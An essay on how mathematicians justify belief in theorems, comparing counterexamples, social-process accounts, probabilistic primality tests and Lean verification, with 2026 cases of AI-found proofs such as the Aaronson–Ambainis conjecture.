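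Putnam was therefore right about how mathematicians form many of their beliefs, but mathematicians have good reason not to treat tested cases as settling a question. They may be able to prove a statement for all cases at once, while a physicist who wants to know whether a law holds everywhere can only test more cases.

### What a counterexample settles

One genuine exception refutes a general statement in any field, but scientists often cannot tell whether they have found one. In the nineteenth century Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. Astronomers kept the laws, and Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviation. In 1846 observers found Neptune there. The failed prediction had also depended on the assumption that astronomers knew about all the large planets, and that assumption was wrong.

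The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in *Proofs and Refutations* that mathematicians have similar room to manoeuvre. His main example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that

V − E + F = 2

where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has twice as many of each, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Some mathematicians replied that the hollow cube was not a proper polyhedron. Others narrowed the theorem, or searched the proof for a hidden assumption that the hollow cube violates. Lakatos thought that definitions and theorems developed together through such exchanges.

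In a later essay, he called a theory quasi-empirical if its consequences can count against its axioms, as a failed prediction counts against a physical theory. For example, the contradiction Russell derived from Frege's axioms counted against them.

Lakatos gives a persuasive account of how mathematicians arrive at a definition, but once they have fixed it, a counterexample leaves much less room for dispute. Nobody could defend the Jacobian conjecture against Alpöge's map by arguing that the map was not really polynomial, and mathematicians could only move to a different conjecture.

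A counterexample quickly convinces people that a claim is false only if they can check it. Readers confirmed Alpöge's counterexample with fractions, but Simpson's 1998 paper against Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem was a long argument, and Voevodsky kept believing the theorem for 15 years.

### Repetition, use and the social process

Repeating a calculation, unlike repeating an experiment, does not test nature. Checking mathematics is more like checking science when people reach the same result by different routes. In the early twentieth century the French physicist Jean Perrin measured the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance by several unrelated methods. The agreement between his results helped persuade sceptics that atoms exist, because separate mistakes would have been unlikely to give the same number.

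A second proof can support a theorem in a similar way. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from an *n* × *n* table of numbers. The conjecture is that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic proved the number of steps grows at least roughly as fast as the exponential of (log n)^(4/3), and that OpenAI proved the same with the smaller exponent 5/4. The proofs therefore differ in at least some steps, and an error in one need not affect the other.

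The best-known comparison between trust in mathematics and trust in science comes from the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. They read, doubt, simplify, teach and generalize the proof, and use the theorem in other work. According to a passage quoted in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016), the mathematical community eventually considers the theorem established after "enough generalization, enough use, and enough connection".

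Scientific theories also gain trust with use, but from a different kind of evidence. Two centuries of successful engineering showed that Newton's laws work at ordinary speeds, but did not test them near the speed of light, where they fail. A correct proof already covers every case, so using a theorem does not widen the range in which it is reliable. Use gives mathematicians more chances to notice a mistake, as when Granville and Soundararajan derived a suspicious result from a flawed lemma.

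The social account also implies that most theorems have little support. Koenig (2014), in *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*, quotes De Millo and colleagues' remark that only "a tiny fraction" of new theorems come to be understood and believed by many mathematicians. The social process can also fail. For years, mathematicians treated the Jacobian conjecture as a theorem.

De Millo and colleagues criticized the formal verification of computer programs. They thought nobody would read long, dull proofs that programs are correct, so people would have no reason to believe them. In his *Letter to the Editor* the same year, Lamport objected that they had compared a reasonable kind of engineering with an unrealistic version of verification that only its most naive supporters defended. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009)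 accepts that proof is a social activity but denies that formal verification conflicts with this.

The events of 2026 support this reply. Dozens of people rebuilt the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and others examined its statement, although nobody read all seventeen million lines before believing the result. Earlier that year, people had tried to break Lean's kernel and reported the faults they found. This checking is a social process, but readers now doubt the statement and the checker more than the proof.

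### Random tests for prime numbers

Mathematicians do not count some very strong evidence as proof. A clear example comes from the Miller–Rabin test for primes. To test 25, write the number before it, 24, as 8 × 3. Then choose a number *a* from 1 to 24 at random and find the remainders when a³, a⁶ and a¹² are divided by 25. If 25 were prime, either the first remainder would be 1 or one of the three would be 24.

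For a = 2 the remainders are 8, 14 and 21, so 25 is certainly composite. For a = 7 they are 18, 24 and 1, so 25 passes. It passes for four of the 24 choices of a (1, 7, 18 and 24), which is within the limit of a quarter that holds for every odd composite number.

The probability that a composite number passes 50 rounds, with a new random choice each time, is therefore at most 4⁻⁵⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Human referees make errors far more often than this, yet mathematicians do not call 50 passes a proof that a number is prime.

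The error bound of a probabilistic primality test limits the chance that a composite number passes, not the chance that a number that has passed is composite. *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification* (2020) makes the two easy to confuse by describing the bound as the chance that the test is wrong when it identifies a number as prime. The product of two large primes is composite with probability 1, however many rounds of the test it passes.

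The probability that a number is composite after the test depends on how likely it was to be composite before. About one in 345 odd numbers of 300 digits is prime, so the odds that a randomly chosen one is composite are 344 to 1. A prime always passes, so after *k* passes the odds are at most 344/4^k to 1.

| Rounds passed | Greatest chance that a composite number passes them all | Greatest chance that a random 300-digit odd number that has passed them is composite |
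|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 25% |
| 10 | 1 in a million | 0.03% |
| 50 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ |

The true chances of error are much lower than these limits, because most composite numbers fail the test for nearly every choice. After 50 rounds, the chance of error for a randomly chosen number is negligible compared with the risk of a fault in the program or its source of random numbers. Aaronson, in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, made this point about random numbers to a reader who wanted mathematicians to accept any method with a lower error rate than published proofs. He also repeated an old joke that randomized methods are good enough for air traffic control but not for a mathematics journal.

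### Whether a proof has to be transferable

The philosopher Don Fallis has argued that mathematicians' refusal to accept such tests is hard to defend. They accept proofs that leave out steps, are very long or rely partly on computers, all of which carry a larger risk of error. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002), Fallis looked for a goal of mathematicians that would explain the refusal and concluded that perhaps no goal connected with knowledge does.

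Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, argues that acceptable proofs are transferable, meaning that experts can judge them without trusting the author, and that probabilistic proofs are not transferable. Suppose a paper claims that 25 is prime because it passed a probabilistic primality test with four randomly chosen numbers, 1, 7, 18 and 24. All four calculations are correct, but the argument fails because the author either did not choose the numbers at random or left out the choices for which 25 failed. Readers cannot discover this from the paper.

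In *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, Jackson (2009) replied that Easwaran's definition of transferability is unsuitable, and that randomized arguments are transferable under any suitable definition. A reader can repeat the test with her own random choices instead of trusting the author. She has to trust her source of random numbers, but a reader of an ordinary proof likewise has to trust her own attention. A definition of transferability that requires every step to be convincing as written also excludes too much, since mathematicians accept many proofs that need small repairs.

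*Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions* compares random tests for primality with a puzzle about lotteries. Someone who holds one of ten million tickets can be almost sure that it will lose, but most people would not say she knows this before the draw. The comparison may explain why mathematicians hesitate to say they know a number is prime after it passes 50 such tests, but it gives them no reason to be less confident that the number is prime.

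Aaronson gives a practical reason why proof has remained the standard. People who use less rigorous methods may know when to trust their own results, but it is much harder for others who want to build on those results to know. I find this the best defence of transferability, because it makes insisting on proof a sensible rule for people who rely on each other's work, without implying that a proof is always more likely to be right.

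Mathematicians sometimes accept statistical evidence for a step in a proof. Readers of Aaronson's post mentioned a paper by Balister, Bollobás and Walters that reduces a problem in probability to the size of one complicated integral, which they estimated by random sampling. Aaronson said he was nearly as happy with such a step as with a huge ordinary computation. His slight reservation was that programs that use random numbers are hard to debug.

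### Almost certain theorems at a lower price

In 1994 the mathematician Doron Zeilberger predicted that mathematicians would stop insisting on proof when near-certainty was cheaper. He imagined a paper from about 2100 announcing that the Goldbach conjecture (every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes) is true "with probability larger than 0.99999", and that determining its complete truth would cost $10 billion.

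A one in 100,000 chance of error would be low compared with that of ordinary published proofs. Under the illustrative assumptions used earlier, a theorem still had an 11 in 100,000 chance of being false after five careful readers had approved its proof.

It is unclear how anyone would arrive at Zeilberger's figure. The Miller–Rabin test has an error bound because a theorem guarantees that at least three quarters of the possible bases expose a composite number. Testing even numbers gives no such bound, since a false conjecture might fail for only one of them, too large for any computer to reach. The Mertens conjecture, for example, passed billions of tests but is false.

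De Toffoli replies that Zeilberger was wrong to suppose mathematicians already have complete certainty, because they can mistake a flawed argument for a proof. She recommends more rigour, with the help of proof assistants, and expects formalization to improve mathematicians' understanding as well.

She wrote in 2024, when formalization was slow and expensive. According to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that the computing for its ten results with Lean proofs cost less than $2,000 per problem. If formal proofs remain this cheap, mathematicians will have less reason to settle for near-certainty than Zeilberger expected.

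### Believing a theorem because Lean accepted it

Some mathematicians think a Lean check gives them the wrong kind of confidence. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". By his standard, he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

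Friedman takes this standard from René Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing he could still doubt. He also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who concedes only when compelled. Friedman sees Lean as a mechanical version of this sceptic but finds its certificate an unsatisfying substitute for a person's own doubt.

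He illustrates the value of personal doubt with an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Anyone who tries to picture a straight line that meets a circle at three points will fail, and the failure will convince them that none exists. Algebra confirms this, because combining the equations of the line and the circle gives a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions. But failing to imagine something is unreliable evidence that it does not exist. Many mathematicians of the early nineteenth century assumed that a continuous curve must have a tangent at most of its points, until Karl Weierstrass presented one in 1872 that has no tangent at any point.

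Friedman is right that someone who only hears that Lean accepted a proof is relying on other people, as mathematicians usually do outside their own speciality. But unlike with most authorities, anyone can run the checker again. A person who has studied a proof and convinced herself can still be wrong, as happened with the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

### Two proofs of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

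Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random data much faster than an ordinary one. The data is a string of 0s and 1s, and they measured speed by how many times the computer has to read from it. After T readings, the probability that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits of the string, and its value always lies between 0 and 1.

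Their conjecture is about how much single bits affect such polynomials. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the squared change in f when the bit flips, averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. The conjecture is that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of f and d is its degree, however many bits there are. If this is true, an ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential bit until the others hardly matter, and can predict the quantum computer's answer for most strings without many more readings.

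In November 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted *Quantum speedups need structure* (2019), a 19-page claimed proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson, who had helped to pose the problem, first wrote in his blog post *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that he expected the proof to hold up. On 20 November he added that he had worked through the whole paper, taking some standard facts on faith, and that the proof was "great". Paata Ivanishvili then found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma. The proof was wrong, and Keller withdrew the paper on 2 December.

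In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced another proof, which its research system had found on the third day of a run with an unreleased Anthropic model. This time Aaronson had not yet understood the argument when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed the proof because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone over and understood it.

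The experts were four researchers at MIT and Stanford who had proved a special case of the conjecture's prediction in August. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) reorganized the argument into four main steps and related each to earlier work. They also simplified it, which weakened the numerical result. They disclosed that they had used Anthropic's public models while working to understand the proof, so their reading was not completely independent of the company whose model had helped find it.

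### What understanding adds

Experts who understand a proof provide a check that fails in different ways from Lean. They work with the ordinary meaning of the theorem, so they may notice if the formal statement says something else, and a fault in the kernel does not affect them. Suppose that a Lean check and a quick reading of the statement leave one chance in 500 that the result is wrong. Suppose also that experts would accept a wrong result one time in ten and would always accept a correct one. Once they accept it, the chance that it is wrong is

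(0.002 × 0.1) / (0.002 × 0.1 + 0.998) ≈ 0.0002

or about one in 5,000. But experts who know that Lean has accepted a proof may stop looking for mistakes. If this made them accept a wrong result half the time, the remaining doubt would be about one in 1,000. Understanding therefore removes between half and nine tenths of the doubt, but there was little doubt left to remove. It adds far more when a proof has no formal version, as with the 2019 paper, though one expert's reading is clearly not enough.

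Mathematicians sometimes have a Lean certificate for a proof they don't understand. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with Lean code, but that nobody seemed to have understood it yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, described part of the new one as "some alien craziness". Aaronson was still "pretty sure" that the proof was correct.

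A human-readable version can also appear very quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves. Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with the dispute over Connes's conjecture, where outsiders argued for weeks because a Lean proof had no comparable human account.

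Understanding is also valuable for reasons other than confidence. Weatherall and Wolfson describe Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought the oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because people develop new concepts and methods while searching for proofs. Similarly, if a machine correctly predicted the result of every experiment, physicists would have excellent reasons to believe its predictions, but they would still want to know why the predictions were true.
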